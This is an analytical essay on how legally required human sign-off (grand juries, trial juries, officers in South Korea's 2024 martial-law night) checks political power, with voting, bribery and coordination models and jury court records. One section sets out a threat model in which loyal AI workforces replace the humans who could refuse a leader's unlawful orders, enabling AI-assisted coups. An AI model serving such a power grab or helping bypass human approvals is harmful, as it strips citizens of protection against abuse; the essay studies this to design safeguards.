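# Legally required human sign-off as a check on political power

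## Required human sign-off and why AI raises its importance

Many government actions are lawful only if a particular human being approves them. In the United States, a federal prosecutor usually cannot try anyone for a felony until a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the evidence in secret, has voted to approve the charge. In February 2026, prosecutors in Washington asked a grand jury to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The grand jury refused (ABC News, *DOJ fails to secure indictments for Democratic members of Congress*, 2026). Without an indictment, there was no case on the court's docket (JURIST, *Grand jury declines to indict US lawmakers over ‘illegal orders’ video*, 2026).

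A grand juror holds a sign-off role, which is a position whose human holder must approve an act before the law treats it as valid. Most criminal cases cannot start unless a prosecutor agrees to bring them, and trial jurors must agree before a court can convict. A judge must sign most warrants before the police may search a house. Election officials must certify a count before it becomes final. In many countries, a hospital needs a doctor's signature to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, and a builder needs a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings of a large structure. The newest type of sign-off role comes from laws on artificial intelligence, some of which require a person to oversee a high-risk system and be able to intervene in it.

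All of these are veto points, steps in a decision at which one person or body can stop it. The term also covers parliaments and presidents, who make policy, whereas someone in a sign-off role usually makes no policy and is only asked to approve a single case. Advisers fall outside the definition, because a minister can hear a lawyer's objection and proceed anyway.

A sign-off role can look like a formality for a long time. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) reports that federal grand juries almost never rejected a prosecutor's charges until the last two years. That record could reflect rubber-stamping, which is routine approval without judging the case, or a long run of sound charges, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

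### Duties and powers

What a holder can do with the role depends heavily on whether the law gives them a choice. A ministerial duty is one the holder must perform once set conditions are met. A land registrar who receives a correct form and the fee has to record the sale, whatever they think of the buyer, and a court can order them to do it if they refuse. A discretionary power is one the holder may use or not use on their own judgment. A prosecutor who is sure that a suspect is guilty may still lawfully decide that the case is not worth bringing.

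Many roles fall between the two. A judge asked for a warrant must apply a legal test, but the judge decides whether the evidence meets it. To indict, a grand jury must likewise find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the suspect committed it. The standard is low and the grand jury hears only the government's side, so refusals for lack of probable cause ought to be rare.

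An official who refuses to perform a ministerial duty delays the action for about as long as a court takes to step in, and may be punished afterwards. An official who declines to use a discretionary power can block it until someone changes the law, finds another route or replaces the official.

### Ways of withholding approval

Open refusal is only one way to withhold cooperation, and people in South Korea used several in a single night. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members have the constitutional power to demand that a president lift it. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross the airspace over Seoul. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Kim turned down the first request at 22:46, and refused three times in all, because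 nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, some 40 minutes late. At 01:02, the lawmakers who had got inside voted to end martial law. *The Martial Law Crisis* (The Diplomat, 2025) also reports three refusals and puts the delay at over 40 minutes.

Of the officers who resisted that night, Kim most clearly held a sign-off role. He asked the purpose of a flight and withheld clearance when he got no proper answer. He did not need to claim any right to judge the president's decree. Even a narrow, rule-bound duty gives its holder some leverage when the people asking for approval cannot meet the conditions.

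Other officers delayed. Soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers went to a nearby convenience store and ate instant noodles, according to The Korea Times (2024). Delay needs no legal right and is easy to deny later, but it works only if something else happens in the meantime, which here was the Assembly's vote. An officer can also say yes and then not follow through. Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, answered "Yes" to the president's repeated instructions to bring the lawmakers out, according to another report in The Korea Times (2024). His subordinates told him it could not be done, and he did not issue the command again. By Won's account, the police chief obeyed only in part, sending officers to the Assembly but not cooperating with orders to arrest its members.

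Resigning and approving under protest are weaker ways to stop an act than refusing to sign. An official who resigns avoids taking part but lets the ruler fill the vacancy. Whether the resignation hurts the ruler depends on how easily the ruler can find a replacement who will approve. Approval under protest makes the act fully valid, but it leaves a written objection that may help a court or an opposition party later. For an official with a ministerial duty, though, resignation and approval under protest may be the only lawful ways to dissent.

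The Korean accounts need some care. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Forces, said that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because he judged it clearly illegal. He said this three days later, on a YouTube channel run by an opposition lawmaker, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Within weeks both Kwak and Lee were under arrest for sending troops to parliament, according to DW. Men in that position have strong reason to describe their conduct as resistance. Kim's refusals are better evidence because their times are recorded, but nobody can know what would have happened without them. Vague orders and reluctant soldiers also slowed the operation, and citizens had gathered outside the Assembly.

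### What AI would change

The case that AI makes sign-off roles more important rests on an argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report starts from an old observation that even dictators rely on other people to carry the weapons, run the ministries and keep the economy going. Those people sometimes refuse orders they find illegal or repugnant, and a leader who expects refusal has to hold back.

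In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson tells the podcast host Daniel Filan that a head of state who wants to remove the limits on their own power normally has to keep the support of a broad coalition of humans, and so has to offer justifications they can accept. He thinks the starkest case in the United States is the armed forces, because soldiers there strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

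If AI systems could do these people's jobs, including the physical ones through robots, a leader would no longer need the soldier or civil servant who might refuse. Leaders have to win over human personnel, but an AI workforce could be built to be loyal to one person. Forethought's researchers think replacing staff would be especially dangerous at institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. The replacement would not have to be complete. Davidson suggests to Filan that a tenth of a military might be enough for a coup if the rest does nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

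The argument could fail at several points. It applies only if AI outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and if governments give it real authority. AI systems are also unlikely to be personally loyal to leaders by default. Forethought acknowledges that there would be strong pressure to build systems that obey the law, particularly in armies. Its researchers still worry because leaders have an interest in loyal systems and because wars and pandemics tend to leave less time for scrutiny.

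Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* returns to the subject, with the Korean commanders as its main example. They refused orders and, according to the post, "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". Forethought argues that as AI takes over government work, nobody will be left to refuse or deliberately delay such orders. The post also mentions reports that the US military has already used Anthropic's model Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in fighting with Iran. Those uses assisted human officers, who could still have said no, so they are evidence that armed forces are adopting AI but only weak evidence that it is about to replace officers.

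One proposed remedy is "law-following AI", which the post supports and which would train government AI systems to put the law ahead of their instructions. If that worked reliably, it would matter much less whether people refused illegal orders. But a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. A system that defers to the president offers no protection, one that defers to a committee gives the committee power, and commanders may not trust one that decides for itself. Forethought's researchers therefore propose, among other rules, that several senior officials should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, possibly with a veto for judges.

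### Leverage from law instead of labour

That proposal rests on an idea that needs testing, which is that a role the law reserves for humans can survive after human labour is no longer needed, so a ruler would still have to ask for one form of human cooperation. Soldiers have leverage because the army needs them, and they lose it once robots can do the fighting. A grand juror's leverage comes from the law, which accepts only a human's vote. Software could read the evidence and return a vote in seconds, but that vote would have no legal effect.

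A missing signature stops an act only if other people treat the act as invalid without it. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes how a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law in 1952. In 2024 soldiers, police and officials accepted the Assembly's vote, and martial law was lifted. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that a court has since sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The Assembly's legal power was much the same both times. If machines replace the guards and clerks who check for the signature, the juror's vote will be only as effective as those machines' instructions to respect it.

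### Two standing objections

A government with a majority in parliament can repeal the clause that requires a signature. It may not need to, because it can instead bypass the role by reaching the same result through a route that does not require the sign-off, or capture the role by appointing people who will approve or pressuring the holder to do so. A safeguard's vulnerability depends partly on where it is written down. The American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any point, according to Forethought's post. A statute is harder to pass and remove than a directive, and entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law.

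Forethought's researchers accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they recommend, but they offer two replies. First, some safeguards spread power among people who would lose out if those safeguards were removed, and who would fight to keep them. Second, many leaders are opportunists who would seize power if they had the means but would not spend years removing the obstacles. The second reply seems fair for a leader who is gradually tempted, but it doesn't apply to one who has planned to seize power from the start.

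The other objection is that a veto works just as well against a legitimate majority. An election official with the power to reject a rigged count could also reject an honest one because their party lost. The US administration made a similar complaint about the video in the grand jury case. Its censure letter to Senator Mark Kelly, one of the six lawmakers, accused him of "counseling servicemembers to refuse particular operations that you have characterized as illegal", as quoted by ABC News. Whether or not the charge is fair, someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and a person who refuses an order makes that decision themselves. Even Won, who admires the Korean officers, writes that it is generally not desirable for people low in the chain of command to question orders, and reserves resistance for exceptional cases.

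The law usually makes the role ministerial, meaning that the official must sign once the legal requirements are met. This prevents an official with a grudge from blocking an elected government, but it also takes away the official's lawful means of resisting a government that no longer deserves obedience. No wording of the duty removes this trade-off entirely.

### The open questions

Whether sign-off roles can check political power depends on three things. The first is whether refusing to sign gives the holder real leverage or only causes a delay until somebody else signs. The second is how easily those in power can abolish, bypass or capture the role. The third is whether lawmakers can deliberately protect it, for instance by entrenching it, requiring several approvals or drawing the holders at random from a large pool.

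Different kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. Formal models can show when a refusal blocks a decision, assuming everyone follows the rules. Legal texts, including the new AI laws, set out what the person whose sign-off is required may do on paper. Experiments can measure how often a human reviewer says no, though the reviewer usually has little at stake. Existing systems that require two or more people to authorise an act show that such a rule is workable, but seldom how it would fare against a head of state. Constitutional data show how long protected rules last. Historical and statistical studies can compare many countries, but places where judges resist also differ in other ways. Court records are precise about the disputes that reached a court, but omit the orders a leader never gave for fear of refusal. Case reports, like those from Seoul, are the best source on how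 a refusal unfolds from minute to minute. They contain much less about officials who signed without comment, because hardly anyone writes about them.

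## Formal models of when a refusal blocks a decision

How much a refusal matters depends first on how many other people could sign instead. Suppose any one of ten prosecutors may lawfully sign a charge, and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the government gets its signature about 89% of the time. In general, if any one of n officials may sign and each independently complies with probability p, the probability of approval is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

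Each of these ten prosecutors is likely to refuse, but together they rarely block the decision. One prosecutor's refusal changes the outcome only if the other nine also refuse, which happens about 13% of the time, so an official who thinks somebody else would have signed anyway is usually right. Refusals are even less effective in a larger pool. If a ruler can ask 300 officials, at least one will agree 95% of the time, even if each has only a 1% chance of agreeing.

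A decision that requires everyone's agreement can often fail even when each person is very likely to agree. If all twelve jurors must vote to convict, and each independently does so with probability 95%, the chance of a conviction is 0.95^12, or about 54%. In general, if n people each independently agree with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is p^n.

Many bodies fall between these extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a formula for the probability that at least k of n people approve, if each approves independently with probability p. The formula adds up the probability that exactly j people approve, C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The prosecutors' case is k = 1, and the trial jury's is k = n. A US federal grand jury has between 16 and 23 members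 and needs 12 votes to indict, so with all 23 seats filled and everyone present, k is 12 and n is 23.

| Chance that each person approves | Any one of 10 | 12 of 23 | All of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 99% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 84% | 0.2% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 7% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 54% |

Under the grand jury's rule, a small change in each juror's chance of approving can greatly change the chance of an indictment when approval is moderately likely, but has little effect otherwise. The chance of an indictment also depends on attendance. If each juror has a 60% chance of approving, it falls from 84% when all 23 jurors attend to 17% when only 16 do.

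Sah and Stiglitz model reviewers who approve good proposals more often than bad ones but make mistakes in both directions. Requiring more approvals stops more proposals of both kinds. Suppose jurors approve sound charges 80% of the time and abusive ones 40% of the time. If 12 of 23 jurors must approve, nearly all the sound charges and 16% of the abusive ones pass. If all 12 members of a twelve-person jury must approve, almost no abusive charges pass, but only 7% of the sound ones do. In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, majority rule is best when the two kinds of error are equally likely and a proposal picked at random is worth nothing on average. A higher threshold makes sense if bad proposals do more harm and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad proposal than to block a good one.

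### Correlated refusals and repeated attempts

All these figures assume that people decide independently, and they rarely do. If the ten prosecutors always act alike, perhaps because their professional body has told them not to sign, they count as one person and the chance of approval drops from 89% to 20%. If the twelve jurors always act alike, the chance of conviction rises from 54% to 95%. Partial correlation gives results in between. For example, if each group acts alike half the time and its members decide independently otherwise, the chance of approval is about 55% and the chance of conviction about 75%.

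Correlation between signers' choices makes a block more likely where one signature is enough to approve a decision, and less likely where everyone must sign. A ruler who appoints a whole panel will tend to get members who approve together, which is less likely when members are drawn at random from a divided public.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of approval, as a larger pool does. A prosecutor with a 30% chance of getting an indictment from any one grand jury has a 66% chance of getting at least one in three tries, if the law allows three tries and the panels decide independently. If the first panel refused because the evidence was weak, the next will probably refuse too, so trying again helps much less.

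### Three conditions for leverage

The calculations so far cover only whether someone signs. A refusal stops the act only if the act needs the approval, the refuser is hard to replace, and the people who carry out the act stop when the approval is missing. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, a refusal works only about half the time.

Colonel Kim's refusals over Seoul met the conditions for a while, because the helicopter crews needed his clearance and waited for it. A grand jury's refusal meets the first and third conditions well in ordinary times, but it meets the second less well if a prosecutor can go to another grand jury.

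The third condition changes most when machines carry out the act. Suppose an unauthorised operation needs all of fifty people to take part, and each independently has a 90% chance of ignoring the missing signature. The chance that all fifty do so is about 0.5%. Real operations can go ahead without some of their participants, and soldiers watch what their neighbours do, but needing many people still gives some protection. The decisions of fifty copies of one AI system with the same instructions are perfectly correlated, so if there is a 90% chance that one copy will proceed, there is a 90% chance that they all will.

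The same correlation could also make a machine a better safeguard than a person. A system built so that it cannot act without a valid signature would stop every time one was missing, and nobody could bribe or frighten it. The third condition then depends on who can change the system's instructions. Its designers can require several people to approve such a change, for instance through threshold cryptography, which divides control of a secret key among them. That protection fails if one person can replace the whole system.

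Machines may also remove a ruler's reason for accepting limits. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who recruits supporters by promising them rewards and is then tempted to withhold them. Supporters can believe the promises if they can meet in a court or council, judge the leader together and remove from power a leader who cheats them. A leader does not have to promise an army of machines anything, so one who relied on such an army would have less to gain from giving human allies this power.

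### Veto players

Political scientists more often study approval by parliaments, presidents and parties than by lower-level officials. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines veto players as individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, are established by the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition.

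The theory compares what each player wants with the current policy. In a simple example, policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, the current policy is at 5, and a ruler wants 10. A veto player whose favourite policy is 4 will reject any move towards 10. One whose favourite is 6 will accept anything from 5 to 7, because 7 is as close to 6 as 5 is, so a ruler who makes the proposals gets 7. Adding a second veto player whose favourite is 8 doesn't change the result, because that player would also accept 7.

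The textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) explains that policy is harder to change when there are many veto players and they want different things. Predicting which policy results also requires knowing who makes the proposals. For sign-off roles, this implies that ten approvers who share the ruler's views are no stronger a check than one. The check depends on whether at least one approver disagrees with the ruler about the act in question.

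A veto also protects only the status quo. It helps where the default is safe, as when a psychiatric patient goes free unless a doctor signs, but not against a government that does harm by doing nothing, such as by never calling an election. Emergency powers already in force become the new status quo, which is why the Korean lawmakers had to get into their building and vote to lift them.

### Buying and threatening the signers

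The models so far treat each person's chance of approving as fixed, but a ruler can try to raise it with bribes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing, so a committee is not necessarily more expensive to bribe than a single official.

In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green space, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it. Each neighbour would lose the equivalent of $1,000 if the sale went through, and two yes votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $1,000 if that vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the result.

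Each neighbour does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two vote the same way, the neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and a yes earns a penny. If they split, a yes vote causes the $1,000 loss, but the developer covers that loss and adds a penny. All three neighbours therefore vote yes. Because no single vote is then pivotal, the developer pays only three cents in total, and the neighbours lose $3,000 between them.

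The neighbours cannot defeat the scheme by talking it over, because each still does better by voting yes, unless they can make binding contracts with one another. The scheme works on a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer has to compensate every voter in full. Buying a conviction from a twelve-person jury is therefore expensive, although preventing one still requires bribing only a single juror.

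Secret voting weakens the scheme because the buyer can no longer see whose vote was pivotal. Offers can then depend only on the committee's decision, and Dal Bó calculates that the buyer of a three-member committee must fully compensate two members for their losses. With 23 members under majority rule, the buyer must fully compensate twelve, whereas open votes would cost almost nothing to buy. The cheap scheme works again if a spy in the room tells the buyer how each member voted.

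Open voting lets people hold a named official responsible. In Dal Bó's three-member committee, secrecy stops raising the price of capture once being seen to vote yes hurts a member at least twice as much as the decision itself does. Open voting also lets the public identify and remove members who sold their votes. His model thus gives a reason for secret ballots in general elections and open votes in legislatures, where constituents are watching. A juror looks more like a voter than a legislator, because jurors represent nobody and serve briefly.

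There is some sign of this logic in practice. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony about Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, who seems to have tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes this expects their own vote to change nothing and will sell it for less, so bribing more people than necessary can cost less overall. But a court convicted Hoffa of jury tampering in 1964, and the story of the three neighbours leaves out the risk of being caught. Dal Bó's scheme also works only if people believe the buyer's promises, even though the large payments never fall due. A ruler known for cheating supporters would have trouble using it, for the reason Myerson gives.

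Threats make capture cheaper still. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) takes its title from the offer of "silver or lead" that Colombian drug cartels made to judges and other officials. Suppose that, because of conscience and legal risk, an official would do the cartel a favour only for a bribe of at least 100. If the cartel can also threaten to punish a refusal, and the official would pay 70 to avoid the punishment, a bribe of 30 is enough. Carrying out the punishment also costs the cartel money, but only when somebody refuses.

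When groups can threaten officials as well as bribe them, those with less at stake can afford to corrupt officials, so corruption spreads. Officials are worse off whether they refuse and are punished or accept a bribe that no longer compensates them for giving in, so able people with better options stop applying for the job. Dal Bó and colleagues count nonviolent threats too, such as malicious prosecutions and media smear campaigns, which are more likely tools for an elected government. Legal immunity makes malicious prosecution less of a threat. In their model, it reduces corruption where the courts are weak, although it also shelters corrupt officials.

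In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of the 1,098 mayors in one region step down. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. A ruler who wants signatures can use the same method to force out officials who refuse to sign.

### Refusal as a signal to others

An official's refusal may prompt wider resistance even if the ruler can threaten or replace that official. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power when they expect citizens to resist violations together. Resisting alone is dangerous, so each citizen needs some assurance that others will join in, and citizens often disagree about what counts as a violation.

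*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) tests a small version of Weingast's model in the laboratory. A leader faces two citizens. If the leader takes from one of them, the victim loses 6 units and the leader gains 3, of which the leader can pass 1 to the other citizen to buy their support. The attempt fails only if both citizens challenge it, and a challenge costs something whether or not it works. A beneficiary who cares only about money will never challenge, and the victim, knowing this, won't either.

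A refusal to sign can help because everyone learns from it at the same moment that something is wrong. The citizens in Weingast's model have no sign-off roles, so this extends the model, but it fits his later work. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law depends on ordinary people punishing violations, for instance by withdrawing cooperation, and that they can do so together only if some institution gives them a common standard of what is punishable. The standard works only if it is clear and open. Strangers can apply "no trial without an indictment" more easily than "no unreasonable emergency measures", because the second requires each of them to guess how the others will interpret it.

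The experiments support part of this. Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 participants, mostly in games where the same people met repeatedly. Leaders retaliated against beneficiaries who took the victim's side. In nine of the eight-round games where exploitation became the norm, the beneficiary alone resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made that person the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance in later rounds rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Cason and Mui later found the same rates of resistance when groups, instead of individuals, made each decision.

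Private messages between the citizens also helped, but it mattered whether the beneficiary announced an intention to resist. Both citizens resisted in 48 to 70% of cases when both had announced it, but in at most 4% when the beneficiary had not. An official who refuses to sign is like the beneficiary in that the official is usually not the victim and would have done better by going along. An official's refusal may therefore be more persuasive than the victim's own protest.

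The leader could not see those messages, but a ruler can normally see an official's refusal. An official has to refuse openly to alert others, and doing so invites retaliation. A body that votes in secret can partly avoid this, because outsiders can learn that it refused without learning how each member voted. The participants were also playing for modest sums against leaders who could not arrest them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often officials would resist a real government.

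### What the models leave out

The approval formulas take the proposal as given, but real rulers choose what to ask for. A ruler who expects a refusal may drop the plan or wait for a case in which the official who must sign will find it hard to say no. The chance that an official complies can also change over time, because one refusal may make the next easier and an early dismissal may frighten the remaining officials.

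The models also oversimplify motives. According to Ganghof (2003), veto-player theories share the assumption that people with a veto use it to further their own interests. Many officials whose sign-off is required are not supposed to use it that way, least of all those with a ministerial duty. Rubber-stamping especially weakens the case for adding more reviewers, because if each of them approves good and bad proposals at the same rate, no required number of approvals can separate the two.

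Most of these models also assume that a blocked act stays blocked, so they cannot show the value of delay. They also hold the rules fixed or let only the signers change them. In one version of Dal Bó's model, the committee can respond to the buyer's offers by switching to unanimity before it votes on the project, so the buyer can never capture it without paying. The buyer cannot relax the voting rule, though a ruler with a majority in parliament often can.

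## Court records of juries that refuse to charge or convict

Court records of jury refusals go back more than three centuries, further than the records for almost any other sign-off role. A trial jury's refusal to convict is much harder to undo than a grand jury's refusal to charge.

### Why a trial jury can refuse

In 1670 the authorities in London locked the Quakers out of their meeting house, so William Penn preached in the street. Prosecutors charged him and another Quaker, William Mead, over an unlawful assembly. The jurors would say only that Penn was guilty of speaking in Gracechurch Street, which was not a crime. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food or drink. When they acquitted both men, the court fined the jurors and jailed those who refused to pay.

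One of the jurors, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment and won. In Bushell's Case, Chief Justice John Vaughan reasoned that a judge cannot know that a jury decided wrongly, because he does not know what the jurors knew or whom they believed. Since then, judges in England, and later in America, have had no power to punish jurors for their verdict.

Jurors also give a general verdict, "guilty" or "not guilty", without reasons, so a judge who suspects that they ignored the law has no reasoning to review. An acquittal is final because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence. In Fong Foo v. United States (1962), the Supreme Court let an acquittal stand even though the trial judge had plainly been wrong to order it.

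A judge can throw out a conviction that the evidence cannot support, but nobody can turn an acquittal into a conviction. Jurors can therefore stop the state from punishing someone but cannot force it to punish.

Jury nullification occurs when a jury believes the defendant broke the law but acquits because it will not enforce that law. Jurors formally have little discretion, because they swear to apply the law as the judge explains it, but nobody can enforce that duty against a jury that acquits.

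### Nullification from Zenger to Sparf

In 1734 grand jurors in New York refused to indict John Peter Zenger, a printer whose newspaper had criticised the colony's governor. The Crown charged him anyway by an information, a document that a prosecutor signs without a grand jury's approval. At the trial in 1735, Zenger's lawyer admitted that Zenger had printed the articles. Truth was no defence under the law of the time, so this left the jury almost nothing to decide, but the jurors acquitted him. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025) adds that grand jurors also refused to indict leaders of the Stamp Act protests in 1765, and that the men who demanded the Fifth Amendment's right to indictment meant it as a check on federal power.

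A government that expects juries to refuse can remove them from the process. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 did this for people accused of escaping slavery. A federal commissioner decided each case without a jury, and earned $10 for sending the person back but only $5 for a release. Juries kept a role only when the government prosecuted people who had helped someone escape. After a crowd in Boston freed Shadrach Minkins in 1851, prosecutors won no convictions against his rescuers, but in Cleveland in 1859 they convicted both of the Oberlin rescuers who stood trial.

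It is often hard to say which of these verdicts were nullification. In Pennsylvania, jurors took about 15 minutes to acquit Castner Hanway of treason after a slaveholder died in a fight at Christiana. The judge had told them that the facts did not amount to treason, so they may have been following the law.

In Sparf v. United States (1895), the Supreme Court held that jurors have a duty to take the law from the judge. Two sailors were on trial for murdering a ship's officer, and the jury asked whether it could convict them of manslaughter instead. The judge replied that nothing in the evidence would justify that, and the Court approved his answer. Jurors still have the power to disregard the law and acquit, but under Sparf judges need not tell them so, and most courts don't let defence lawyers tell them either.

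In United States v. Dougherty (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington defended the practice of not telling jurors about nullification, their power to acquit a defendant even when the law calls for a conviction. It compared nullification to driving slightly above the speed limit. Drivers know that the police tolerate a few extra miles an hour, but the court reasoned that they would go much faster if the signs told them to choose their own speed.

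A juror who talks openly about nullification also risks removal. In United States v. Thomas (1997), the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge may dismiss a juror who intends to ignore the law, but not if the juror might instead be doubting the evidence. Jurors who want to nullify therefore have good reason to keep quiet about it, which makes nullification even harder to count.

### What happens when jurors know

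Irwin Horowitz tested the judges' fears with mock juries in *The Effect of Jury Nullification Instruction on Verdicts and Jury Functioning in Criminal Trials* (1985). Forty-five six-person juries each considered one of three cases. Some heard ordinary instructions, and others heard one of two versions that mentioned nullification, one more explicit than the other. Juries given the most explicit version were more lenient towards a defendant accused of a mercy killing but harsher on a drunk driver who had killed someone. They also spent less of their discussion on the evidence. In a 1988 follow-up, Horowitz found similar effects when the defence lawyer told jurors about their power to nullify, and weaker effects when the prosecution argued back.

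Jurors who know they can nullify seem to use the power, but they use it partly according to how they feel about the defendant. This helps a dissident somewhat, but only if jurors find the dissident sympathetic. The experiments also had no real defendant and no government with an interest in the verdict.

Hung juries, which cannot agree on a verdict, are another possible sign of refusal. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (National Center for State Courts, 2002) found an average rate of 6.2% in 30 large urban courts. The federal rate averaged about 2.5% between 1980 and 1997. The study traced many hung juries to weak or ambiguous evidence, so nullification explains only some of them.

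These rates are far lower than the formula for twelve independent jurors predicts, because jurors argue with one another and the minority usually gives way. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel concluded that a juror who holds out to the end usually had allies at the first vote.

A hung jury is a weaker veto than an acquittal because prosecutors may try the case again. One juror can prevent a conviction but can make the result final only by persuading the other eleven to acquit.

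### Acquittals that protected racial violence

The rules that let juries free Penn and Zenger also let them free murderers. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took little more than an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of 14. A few months later they admitted the killing in a paid magazine interview. The state could not try them for murder again, and a grand jury had already refused to indict them for kidnapping.

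Byron De La Beckwith, who shot the civil rights leader Medgar Evers in 1963, stood trial twice in 1964, and both juries deadlocked. Because neither acquitted him, Mississippi could prosecute him again, and a jury convicted him in 1994.

The federal government could sometimes work around such juries, because American law treats it and each state as separate authorities that may both prosecute the same conduct. Alabama failed to convict Collie Wilkins of murdering the civil rights worker Viola Liuzzo in 1965, but within weeks a federal jury convicted him of conspiring to violate civil rights. The bypass produced justice in this case, and a rule against bypassing any jury's refusal would have protected Wilkins as well as people like Zenger.

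Officials in Mississippi had kept Black citizens off the juries that heard these cases. A jury can only apply its members' consciences, so its value as a check depends heavily on how officials choose the jurors.

### Refusing to serve

People can also refuse to serve as jurors. In 1774 Britain's Massachusetts Government Act moved the selection of jurors from the towns to sheriffs appointed by the royal governor. When the colony's highest court opened in Boston that August, the men summoned as grand jurors, including Paul Revere, refused to take the oath, and so did the trial jurors. They objected to the act and to the chief justice, Peter Oliver, whom the colony's assembly had impeached for accepting a salary from the Crown. In other counties, crowds of hundreds or thousands stopped the courts from sitting.

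Unlike Bushell's jury, which stopped one prosecution, the Massachusetts jurors denied the government a working court for any case. They succeeded because nearly everyone refused together and no other pool of jurors would serve.

One person who refuses to take part today has almost no effect, because courts summon more people than they need and call the next person. A judge can punish anyone who ignores a federal summons with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to three days in jail. Someone who tells the judge that they will not apply the law is also kept off the jury.

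Refusing jury service can even help a government. Suppose that one person in ten would never vote to convict under some oppressive law. A jury of twelve drawn at random then has a 72% chance of including at least one such person. If all such people refuse to serve, the chance falls to zero.

### The federal grand jury record since 2025

A grand jury's vote not to indict is called a no bill, or a "no true bill". Just Security's *Zero Evidence* counts at least 18 publicly reported no bills in federal cases between January 2025, when Donald Trump's second term began, and July 2026. This count is usually compared with 2016, when there were six no bills and the Justice Department investigated 151,000 suspects, according to Political Wire's *No Grand Jurors Voted to Indict 6 Democratic Lawmakers* (2026), which quotes NBC News. Zelinsky and Reiser give a figure for 2010. The highest annual count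 in the last decade of published data was in 2007, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026).

| Period | No bills | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 23 | 68,413 criminal cases begun |
| 2010 | 11 | 162,000 proposed indictments |
| 2016 | 6 | 151,000 suspects investigated |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | at least 18 | unknown |

The recent count of 18 refusals in a year and a half is hard to compare with the 2007 figure, although the rate appears lower. The older figures come from the Justice Department's own records, which it has not published for any year since 2016, while the recent one includes only refusals that became public. The definitions also differ. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker*, a report for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, notes that the department's older figures covered only cases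 in which a no bill led prosecutors not to bring charges. A case that went ahead on a lesser charge might not have appeared in them.

The concentration of refusals in Washington is better evidence that something changed. Salky found 13 cases with confirmed no bills (refusals to indict) in the first year of Trump's second term, nine of them in Washington. The administration sent federal officers and troops into the city in August 2025, and by September grand jurors there had refused to indict in at least eight of the resulting prosecutions, according to Just Security. Washington's federal prosecutors charged 95 cases by criminal complaint over eight weeks that late summer and autumn. If the two counts cover roughly the same cases, grand juries refused to indict in about 8% of them.

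Six of Salky's 13 cases involved alleged assaults on federal officers, and others involved threats against the president or charges against his opponents. Three involved ordinary charges of possessing a gun after a felony conviction, so grand jurors evidently did not refuse only when the target was well known. They may have distrusted the whole operation in Washington, or found the evidence in the gun cases poor.

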